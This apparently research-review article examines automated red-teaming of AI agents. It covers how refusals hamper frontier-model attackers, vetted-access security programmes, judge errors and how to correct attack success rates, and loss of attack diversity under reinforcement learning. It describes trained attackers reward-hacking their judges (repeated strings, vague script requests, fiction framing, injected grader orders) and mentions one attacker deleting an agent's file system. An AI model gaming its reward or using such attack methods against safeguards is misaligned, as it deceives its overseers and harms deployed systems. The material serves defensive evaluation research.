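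By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that reasons before it answers, succeeded on only 0.5% of the requests before attack training and 71.0% afterwards, with one message per request. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that safety-trained reasoning models often recognise the task as adversarial and censor their output. An older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 29% on the same test without attack training, so the newer model could presumably have done about as well if it had not censored its output. On that rough assumption, reduced self-censorship accounts for about 28 points of the improvement and greater skill for the other 42.

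Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is "necessary but insufficient" for training an attacker. They have good evidence that it is insufficient, but removing refusals can't be strictly necessary for attacking, since the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, with its refusal training intact, succeeded on 60% of the requests.

A version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse did even worse, at 11.5% in conversations, or 35.5% when it followed a published attack method. This doesn't show that GPT-4o lacked the ability, because changing a model to stop it refusing can also harm its performance in other ways, as it did with some of Panfilov and colleagues' attackers. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions that had refusals removed, and warns that such pairs are "not clean causal counterfactuals".

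Refusal training also doesn't permanently stop anyone who can train the model's weights. Padmakumar and colleagues started from a safety-trained Qwen3-8B instead of an uncensored model to show that such a model could become an effective attacker. Before RL, it already succeeded a third of the time on familiar goals, so it can't have been refusing everything. RL more than doubled that rate. Because RL rewards only attacks that work, and a refusal never works, the gain could include both fewer refusals and more skill. The researchers left the effect of safety training on attack performance to future work.

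### Who can use less restricted frontier models

Laboratories can avoid refusals by attacking with their own helpful-only models, but outsiders rarely get these. Government testers come closer than most. Anthropic gave teams from CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, several configurations of its models, including "completely unprotected versions", according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. However, Anthropic supplied these as targets rather than as attackers, and a model without protective filters may still refuse because of its training.

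For everyone else, the main route in 2026 is a vetted-access programme, in which a laboratory checks who users are and then loosens some restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants, who could test their defences with Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. Demand for such access came partly from defenders whose requests had been refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many people defending computer systems were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

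OpenAI responded by dividing Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. The Blue tier removes external filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol itself still refuses some requests, such as ones to test live systems by trying to break into them. Only the Red tier includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company trained it to refuse less and perform better on certain tasks.

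OpenAI measured how often its models completed sensitive requests, such as writing attacks that chain several software flaws together. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives the completion rates as 1.5% for ordinary Sol, 2.0% for Sol with Blue access, 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Turning off the outside filters raised Sol's rate only from 1.5% to 2.0% because nearly all the refusals came from the model itself.

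OpenAI chose sensitive requests, so a tester with ordinary access would expect a refusal rate below 98.5% in everyday work. The requests also concern hacking software, so the results may not carry over to writing prompt injections. GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training for security tasks, so its other advantages over Sol can't all be attributed to willingness. Still, a study that used Sol as its frontier attacker on similar work would measure almost only refusals.

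Anthropic has a comparable programme with three tiers, which it set out in October in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The table compares them with OpenAI's two. (Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.)

| Tier | Work it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Model still refuses some requests |
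| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, checking that attacks work, security testing | Separate approval; no fine-tuning |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | The only Anthropic tier open to individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, building attack tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
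| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users; review with the US government |

An independent researcher can therefore get Anthropic's defensive tier but not the one for red teaming. A company's own red team must document its security programme, confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance, and show evidence of its testers' skills, such as professional certificates. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Firms that test their clients' systems need a second approval, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves.

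Anthropic warns that its models and filters may still block some permitted work, even for approved users. Both programmes are also about cybersecurity. "Red teaming" may well cover attacks on AI agents, but these tiers include nothing for a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about self-harm, one of the subjects on which Dreadnode's agent ran into refusals.

GPT-5.6-Cyber is OpenAI's most permissive model, but its documentation page, *Daybreak Red*, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Vetted users can give the model instructions and a harness, but they can't train it on successful attacks or by RL against their own agents, as they could with a small open-weight model. Vetted access can therefore make a frontier model much less likely to refuse, but the small model still has the advantage of training on the task.

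### How much of a small model's lead is skill

When a small model is already willing to attack before training, its improvement is mostly a gain in skill. The Microsoft results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are the clearest example. When a model starts with a success rate near zero because it censors itself, as Qwen3.5-9B does, its improvement comes from both greater willingness and greater skill, and we can't tell from success rates alone how much each contributes.

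Leads over frontier models are much weaker evidence of skill. AgentBreaker's leads over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are small enough that modest refusal rates or noise could fully explain them. When Kurakin and colleagues gave attackers little reason to refuse, Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the weaker models. A small specialist could still be more skilled than a frontier model in its specialty, but no comparison so far has shown this while accounting for refusals.

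Someone who needs an attacker now may not need to know why a frontier model scores poorly. A model that refuses to test an agent finds no failures in it, so testers without special access should use the score that counts refusals as failed attacks. A laboratory with a helpful-only model should instead look at the success rate on the cases the frontier model actually attacked, ideally after rerunning the refused cases with the helpful-only version. Researchers could help both groups by reporting refusals and server errors separately from failed attacks, and by reading a sample of the failed attacks for signs that the model underperformed without openly refusing.

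## Attacks that score as successes but are not

Mistakes by the judge can make an attacker look better than it is. A false success is an attack that the judge counts as successful even though the target did not fail in the intended way. Any attacker will produce a few, but a trained attacker can produce many, because training rewards every attack the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

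Robust targets make the problem worse, because an attacker that almost never breaks the target but can easily fool the judge gets most of its rewards from fooling the judge. Because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, a few false ones can have a large effect on the attacker, and PISmith's multiplier would increase that effect.

### What the judge's errors do to the score

A measured success rate depends on three quantities. The true rate is the share of attacks that really work. The detection rate is the share of working attacks that the judge counts, and the false-success rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts by mistake. Then

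measured ASR = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-success rate

Suppose training teaches an attacker nothing new about the target but a good deal about the judge.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 95% |
| False-success rate | 5% | 40% |
| Real successes counted, as a share of all attacks | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| False successes counted, as a share of all attacks | 4.5% | 36% |
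| Measured ASR | 14% | 45.5% |

The measured success rate more than triples even though the attacker has found no new failures. The share of counted successes that are real falls from about two thirds before training to about one fifth afterwards.

Even the first column is a problem for distillation. If researchers used that attacker as a teacher and kept every attack the judge counted as a success, about a third of the student's training examples would be false successes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges in RL, describes six models trained on examples of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of later RL. The review isn't about attackers, but many attackers are also trained on examples first and then with RL.

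False successes also add up over repeated attempts. If a target never fails but the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly scoring each attempt as a success, the measured ASR@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had counted as harmful. The labellers found 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, though the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. The researchers chose the replies to cover several attack methods and targets, so the 22% isn't an estimate for jailbreaks in general. The best-of-N method depended heavily on the judge's mistakes. It makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the methods before the researchers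 corrected for false successes, and the lowest afterwards. Best-of-N exploited the judge without any training, just by selecting from thousands of attempts.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the job detected 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Those figures imply a false-success rate of about 16%, so a target that never failed would still appear to fail in about one test in six. The other three judges, all small general models, erred in the opposite direction, detecting between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Adding one sentence of refusal before the harmful text changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of the cases they had got right. Gao didn't test frontier models as judges, and they would probably do better.

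### Correcting the rate by hand

Rearranging the formula gives

true rate = (measured ASR − false-success rate) / (detection rate − false-success rate)

For the trained attacker in the table, this is (45.5 − 40) / (95 − 40), or 10%. If the tester had instead used the judge's error rates on the attacker's output from before training, the result would have been (45.5 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 45%, almost the same as the uncorrected 45.5%. The hand-checked sample therefore has to come from the trained attacker's own output, and a comparison of attackers needs a separate sample for each one.

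*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction measured on one model can be badly wrong for another. The correction formula divides by the judge's detection rate minus its false-success rate, a difference that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When one judge graded answers to biology exam questions, the difference was 0.38 for a Qwen model and only 0.09 for a Gemma model. In one comparison, applying one model's correction to both ranked the better model lower with high confidence. A small denominator also magnifies sampling error. In the earlier example, the denominator falls from 0.90 to 0.55, so the same error in the measured rate shifts the corrected rate 1.6 times as much.

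A tester can avoid the division by checking two random samples, one of counted successes and one of counted failures:

true rate = measured ASR × share of counted successes that are real + (1 − measured ASR) × share of counted failures that really succeeded

Suppose that 21 of 100 counted successes are real and that one of 100 counted failures is actually a success. The estimated success rate is then 0.455 × 0.21 + 0.545 × 0.01, or 10.1%, with a standard error of about 2 points. At two minutes each, the 200 checks take less than seven hours, which is a small effort to avoid publishing 45.5%. For testers who prefer the first formula, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval and a way to allocate the hand labels that makes it narrower.

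Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the share of counted successes that are real. In the example this gives 9.6%, which is close enough. The shortcut works only if that share comes from the same test, as Gao advises. The share in Gao's own dataset was 83.5%, but nearly half of the replies there were harmful. If a target really failed 5% of the time, the same classifier would report about 20%, and multiplying by 83.5% would still give 17%.

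### False successes that researchers have caught

One AgentBreaker payload only asked the victim to print "hello world", which is harmless. The judge checked only whether the victim did what the payload asked, so it scored this as a success. Lanyado and Cohen later corrected the judge.

The first agent the researchers scanned could run commands, and the attacker deleted its file system, so they restricted the attacker to harmless payloads meant to show that an exploit worked. These payloads are hard to judge. Printed text is proof only if the agent ran the attacker's program, and a language model can write the same text without running anything. Better evidence is something the attacker could obtain only by succeeding, such as the contents of a private settings file, which a code-review agent revealed on the third attempt in the researchers' demonstration.

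Sometimes the effect is real but no actual attacker could have caused it. In a simulated test, software inserts the attacker's text, so an attacker could "succeed" by rewriting content that an outsider could never reach. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues allowed GPT-Red to edit only one tool response or a small number of unprivileged files, and never the user's standing instructions to the agent. Programs and language models checked each final attack against the rules, sometimes including limits on length and format, and an invalid attack earned zero reward. If the attacker replaced a document with an image, the image had to preserve the facts the defender needed for its task. After inspecting the results, the researchers described these checks as highly effective, but they don't report how many attacks the checks rejected, so it's unclear how often GPT-Red would have produced invalid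 attacks without them.

A jailbreak can appear to succeed because the attacker supplied the forbidden content. Suppose a publisher's chatbot must keep the endings of detective novels secret. If a reader pastes in the last chapter and asks for a French translation, the reply will include the murderer's name. A careless judge will count this as a jailbreak, even though the reader has learned nothing. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

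A detector can also check too little. Before Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their general-purpose attacker, they trained attackers for one goal at a time and scored them with simple programs. The malware detector checked only whether the target's reply contained code, because no program can reliably tell malware from legitimate software. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and often earned a reward because the target replied with some code. Attackers also copied the example in their instructions unless the scoring penalised copying.

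The researchers found no significant reward hacking after they switched to many goals, more detailed instructions and a language model that judged each goal using a list of questions specific to that goal. They made these changes together, so any of them could be responsible. The simple detectors still had trouble in the final tests. They counted as successes some replies in which the target refused the exact request but wrote code for part of it or for something related, which may or may not have been dangerous. They also missed code in languages they couldn't recognise.

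When OpenAI replayed human-written attacks from a public competition against GPT-5.6, the automatic grader counted one success, but a person who inspected it found that the model hadn't failed. If the true success rate is close to zero, as it should be for a well-defended agent, most of the counted successes may be errors like this.

### Reward hacking in "The Attacker Moves Second"

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For several of these defences, it used an attacker trained by RL. The attacker ran 32 sessions per case, with five attempts in each session, and saw the target's reply and a score after every attempt.

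One of the defences was StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attacker scored higher when the target was more likely to produce a chosen phrase. The attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it, and it quickly learned to repeat one string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the score rose, but the higher score didn't show whether StruQ could stop an injected instruction.

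Nasr and colleagues recommend using scores that match real-world success as closely as possible and reading the attacks instead of relying on a single number. They checked all their own attacks by hand for any that exploited the scoring. The RL attacker still succeeded against StruQ in every case they tested, and the attacks overall succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. An attacker can therefore hack its reward at one stage of training and still end up very good at the real task.

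### Predicting which loophole an attacker will find

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and it would help to know which ones matter before spending money on training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by GRPO to answer maths problems, and a judge's verdict on each answer was its only reward. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The study covered 14 such tricks and gave each one an exposure score:

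exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

A trick that always fools the judge is harmless if the model never uses it. The 14 tricks appeared in only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in the fine-tuning data before RL, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Only three control runs had no planted tricks.

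The model began to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the trick with the highest exposure was the first to spread. The trick the judge accepted most often spread first in only six runs, and the trick the model used most often did so in only two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, which made the onset fairly predictable.

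A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge had an accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, the model being trained learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one trick by rule. Blocking a trick that had emerged first in earlier runs delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. Exposure correctly predicted which trick would become common first in three of the four runs.

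All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where rewards for real solutions are rare and each accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much as on easy ones. A robust target is a hard problem for an attacker, so if the result carries over, reward hacking is most likely against the strongest targets, where a high success rate is also most impressive.

The study covers one small model, one subject and tricks that the researchers planted, and it didn't train any attackers. Control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. Attackers might be more likely to exploit the judge, though, because several of the 14 tricks are small prompt injections, such as an order to the grader or a fake system message. An attacker writes these far more often than a maths model does, and they can reach the judge if it reads the attack or if the target repeats part of it.

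Reward hacking can also appear without anyone planting it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which the model's replies collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only openings such as "Solution", and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them.

### Checking effects, changing judges and reading the attacks

The most reliable automatic way to avoid counting false successes is to have a program check what an attack did. The program can look for a forbidden tool call, a changed delivery address or a planted secret in an outgoing email, and persuasive text can't influence the result. Nellessen and Kachman measured Slingshot's success this way, so its large improvement can't have come from fooling a language model judge.

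But programs count only what their programmers anticipated. AgentDojo checks effects automatically, but Nasr and colleagues found cases where the check failed and had people settle them. Agents can also exploit the checks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes agents told to pass a test's automatic checks without doing the task. Stronger checks reduced the success rate of these exploits by 18.8 percentage points, so the rate must have been at least 18.8% before. The raw count overstated the reduction, at 22.5 points, because some agents ignored the instruction and did the task.

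Many failures have no effect that a program can check. For example, a language model or a person has to judge whether a chatbot's advice on self-harm is dangerous, because that depends on what the advice means. In such cases, using one judge for training and another for evaluation gives some protection. If the first judge's scores rise and the second's don't, the attacker is probably exploiting the first. Padmakumar and colleagues used a much larger model as the final judge for familiar goals. But that model applied the same lists of questions as the training judge, so an attack that exploited a badly written question could fool both. The programs they used to check new goals were a stricter test, because the attacker had never trained against them.

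Different judges also make many of the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found types of request that several judges misjudged almost unanimously, so a panel of judges isn't a reliable fix. Retraining a judge on known tricks works better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers consisting only of an empty opening, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judge rejected nearly all the tricks they tested, including ones absent from its training. Newer judges still vary widely. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 1.5% of problems, but Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%.

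Human review is the best check on all of these, but people make mistakes too. Two annotators in Gao's study each read 80 harmful replies that had fooled a judge. They disagreed on five, and in two of those a refusal at the start had misled one annotator as it had the judges. Some attacks also need expert review, because an ordinary reader can't tell whether a piece of code is dangerous.

People can't read every attempt in a training run, so a sensible compromise is to compute the reward with programs wherever possible, track a second judge's scores during training, and have people check a sample of the final attacks. Reading a few dozen attacks early in training also helps, because people can easily spot a vague request for a script or an endlessly repeated string.

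### Are small trained attackers more exposed?

Training gives an attacker many more chances to find a judge's flaws than a prompted model gets in an ordinary test, and the attacker's weights retain what works. A frontier model that makes one attempt per case and never sees the judge's verdict cannot adapt to the judge. False successes will therefore tend to favour the trained attacker when the two are compared.

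But any process that selects for a high score can find the same flaws. Best-of-N found them by repetition alone. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, without changing the weights. In one of three settings, 95% of the resulting instructions mentioned the scoring loophole, because the software usually found it quickly. A prompted frontier attacker that keeps notes on which attacks the judge accepted could also end up exploiting the judge's flaws.

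Size probably matters less than training, and a larger attacker could produce either more or fewer false successes. A small attacker may get stuck on crude tricks that are easy to spot, while a large one may find subtler tricks or understand the task well enough not to need any. OpenAI considered strict validity checks necessary even for GPT-Red, a frontier model. In practice, small attackers may be more prone to false successes because their developers often use cheap judges. Padmakumar and colleagues, for example, used either an 8-billion-parameter model or the target itself to judge attacks during training.

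None of these studies measured false-success rates for a small trained attacker and a prompted frontier model on the same cases, but the formula can be used to calculate how large a difference would explain the reported results. AgentBreaker's score rose by 13.7 points in training. If its true rate had stayed at about 52%, its false-success rate would have had to rise by about 29 points to produce that gain, which seems unlikely after the researchers had fixed the judge. Its lead over GPT-5.2 was only 3.0 points. If both attackers had true rates of about 63%, a difference of 8 points in false-success rates would explain that lead. Hand-checking a hundred counted successes and a hundred counted failures from each attacker would show whether their false-success rates differed by close to that much.

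## Finding many failures or the same failure many times

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a thousand copies of one failure count as a thousand successes. The success rate therefore doesn't measure the attacker's coverage, which is the number of distinct failures it found. A developer who has to repair the agent also needs to know the coverage.

Suppose one attacker succeeds in 90% of attempts, always by the same method. Another succeeds in only 30%, spread evenly over twelve methods, each of which exploits a separate fault. In 100 attempts, the first attacker succeeds about 90 times and finds one fault. The second uses each of its methods successfully in 2.5% of attempts, so after n attempts it has found an average of

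12 × (1 − 0.975^n)

faults, or about 11 after 100 attempts. The first attacker is ahead for only three attempts.

When the developer fixes the fault the first attacker found, that attacker's success rate falls to zero and the agent looks safe. If the fault was one of the twelve, the second attacker still succeeds 27.5% of the time. The second attacker is therefore far more useful to a developer who has to fix the agent, although the first is better for checking that one particular repair works.

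### Why reinforcement learning narrows an attacker

When an attacker is rewarded only for success, it gets the same reward for its hundredth success with a method as for its first. Suppose two methods work 60% and 50% of the time, and each round of training makes each method more common in proportion to its success. If they start out equally common, the first is 1.2 times as common as the second after one round and about 80 times as common after 24, even though the second still works half the time. GRPO doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it also favors the more successful method, and researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse.

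Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their own attackers came to present almost every request as material for a novel. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce this loss of diversity. Tava used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which was itself updated once after every two attacker updates. Each attacker update used 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests.

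Tava measured diversity by converting attacks into embeddings and averaging the distances between attacks on the same request. The share of diversity retained is the trained attacker's average divided by the untrained attacker's. The table shows three runs after 24 attacker updates, tested on 26 other requests.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained | 63% | 61% | 63% |
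| Diversity retained, comparing attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| First attempts that succeeded, before and after training | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Most common method's share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Across the three runs, attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14.4% of successes in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level, so a developer who checked only early in training would have missed the later narrowing.

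Tava stopped when diversity fell below a preset threshold, which may make the final figures look slightly worse than they should. But the decline was probably real, because it had lasted for many updates in all three runs.

A second paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by comparing the original set-up with one where the defender never changed and another where the attacker learned at half the rate.

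| Set-up | Diversity retained after 12 updates | Diversity retained after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender updated | 89.1% | 55.2% | 83.7% |
| Defender fixed | 49.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| Defender updated, attacker at half rate | 99.5% | 70.5% | 53.4% |

Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The half-rate attacker kept more diversity, but it also succeeded less often. When each attacker was succeeding 50% to 60% of the time, the half-rate attacker had kept 71% of its diversity and the full-rate attacker had kept 87%, so slower learning alone doesn't fix the narrowing.

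By the end, 83% to 88% of the attacks in the first set-up began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, a ratio of about 1.2, as in the example above. The attacker had mostly stopped using other openings, even though they still worked about half the time.

Tava concludes that the narrowing probably comes from the success-only reward. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes did better than other new attacks. This evidence is indirect, because Tava never changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. Tava also ran each set-up only once. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but their diversity differed by 16 percentage points by then.

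### What each measure of diversity misses

Distance between texts is easy to calculate, but a large distance may reflect new wording rather than a new method. RL-Hammer's developers had rewarded it for varied text, and it earned the reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant sentences. Measures of wording can also be insensitive. In Tava's second study, the share of three-word sequences that differed between attacks on the same request stayed near 95% throughout, while the distance between embeddings fell by about half. Embedding distance is affected by length, however. Longer attacks tend to be closer together, and training made attacks longer, which is why the loss of variety in the first study looks smaller among attacks of similar length.

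Researchers can instead cluster attacks by method and count the clusters, but the count depends on how finely they divide the methods. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,414 different tactics among the successful attacks, which clustering grouped into nine families. Broad labels can also hide a loss of variety. In one of Tava's runs, attacks became more evenly spread across seven families, while those within each family became much more alike.

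The most useful test for a developer is to fix one failure and see which of the other attacks still work. If they all stop working, they were probably exploiting the same fault. However, the result also depends on how broad the fix is. A narrow fix may block only one wording of an attack, which makes a single fault look like many. Teaching the agent to stop whenever a document looks suspicious may block every attack, even if the attacks exploit different faults. The test is also expensive, because the developer may have to retrain the agent for each failure.

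### The larger collection that gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack, according to a November 2026 Help Net Security article, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026). Tava's two papers, from the same month, measure how attackers' range of attacks narrows but don't test whether a narrow collection gives a weaker defence.

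The researchers ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks and kept every attack that worked during training. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attack methods not used in training. They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained each model both by RL and by supervised fine-tuning.

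The table shows the success rate of the most effective of the three test methods. The last row is for PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attacker, described below.

| Source of the training attacks | Qwen, RL | Qwen, fine-tuning | Llama, RL | Llama, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

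PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. The headline comparison, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, a difference of a little under two standard errors if we treat the results as independent. In the other three cases, the two collections differ by one or two tasks. As Zorz points out, the 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because simple attacks had already broken all of them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

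The result shows that a developer can't assume the attacker with more successes will supply the better training data. It doesn't show that training on attacks made an agent worse than it would have been without that training, because both agents in each comparison had been trained on attacks.

He et al. blame repetition. To test this explanation, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details of the task. Software reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques, and another model rated from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks of a kind that neither attacker had produced. The score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen, and the score for PISmith's list stopped improving after the early stages of training, so later attacks evidently added few new techniques.

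This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers haven't checked the ratings against human judgement, and the unfamiliar attacks were all of one type. A useful next test would be to cut PISmith's collection to 4,282 attacks, once at random and once by removing the most repetitive ones. If repetition is the problem, the second version should give the better defence.

After training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, the fine-tuned Llama agents completed only 15% to 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. Some of their apparent resistance to hijacking may be a failure to do the work, so a low hijacking rate isn't enough to show that an agent resists attacks.

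### Remedies and what they achieved

The simplest remedy is a bonus for varied output, like PISmith's. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this, the average distance between attacks rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker varied the setting, from novels to documentaries and training courses, but still hid the request in a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. A stronger version of the reward produced incoherent text. Another technique, which stabilises randomness without a separate reward, didn't lower the success rate but didn't make the attacks more varied either.

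Rewarding new methods works better. Researchers had tried novelty rewards by 2024, in curiosity-driven red teaming and in a method by Beutel and colleagues that rewarded attacks unlike earlier ones. PIPETTE-Red applies the idea to its list of techniques. A successful attack earns a bonus if the techniques on the list explain it poorly, but a failed attack earns none, however original it is. The software updates the list every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an old trick.

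PIPETTE-Red also succeeded most often in training, breaking 70.54% of the tasks on Qwen and producing 8,299 attacks. Its collections were the largest and gave the strongest defence in all four cases, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Across the four cases, agents trained on its attacks lost 15 of 160 tests, compared with 33 for those trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for those trained on PISmith's. The evidence for this remedy is therefore stronger than the evidence that PISmith's collection was worse than RL-Hammer's. However, a language model awards the novelty bonus, so an attacker might learn to make old methods look new to that model.

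The researchers combined these attacks with defence training that also rewards the agent for finishing the user's task. The trained agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as before. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, an attack that searched through up to 248 attempts succeeded on 10.0% of the 40 tasks, down from 92.5%. A defence this strong may bring back the cold-start problem for an attacker trained to find the remaining faults.

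Training against many defenders at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, could help if the defenders have different weaknesses. But an attacker that can't tell which defender it faces may settle on whatever method works against most of them, which would make its attacks even less varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest using many defenders and varying the attacker's instructions, but they tested neither. They also suggest adding attacks in other styles from outside sources to the defender's training, which would expose the defender to more variety even if the attacker stayed narrow.

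Another approach changes the attacker's training objective. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their rewards. In principle, an attack that gets half the reward appears half as often instead of disappearing. Compared with the same model after only supervised fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 8% to 79% and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. This comparison doesn't show how much more varied the attacks were than those of an ordinary RL attacker. The similarity score also reflects both what an attack asks for and how it asks, so some of the improvement may come from a wider range of harmful requests.

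Zymet and colleagues at Capital One trained a tiny model to choose instructions for an attacker, which they left unchanged. Each instruction combined one of about 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 known tactics. Before each attempt, the tiny model scored 500 random combinations, picked one, and learned from the result. It couldn't reuse a combination that had already worked. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, an older model.

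| Choice of instructions | Successes | Distinct requests that worked | Distinct tactics that worked | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Learned, favouring exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Learned, favouring success | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

Favouring success produced almost three times as many successes as favouring exploration, but on fewer distinct requests. It still covered more distinct requests and tactics than random choice, although its attacks were more alike. An attacker can therefore be more repetitive and still find more distinct failures, because it succeeds much more often. The method can only combine requests and tactics that people have already collected, so it won't find a failure that requires a new tactic.

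### Would a frontier model or several small attackers cover more?

None of the studies cited here compares the coverage of a frontier attacker, a group of small attackers and a single small specialist on the same target. Panfilov and colleagues compared success rates rather than coverage, and the variety in Zhou and colleagues' test cases came from GPT-5, not from the attackers.

A frontier model probably knows more methods, and a tester can tell it in plain language to avoid the ones it has already used. But a model with no attack training can be repetitive too. In Tava's first study, the untrained attackers had only 20 successes between them, and 13 used the same method. A frontier model's refusals could also leave whole subjects untested.

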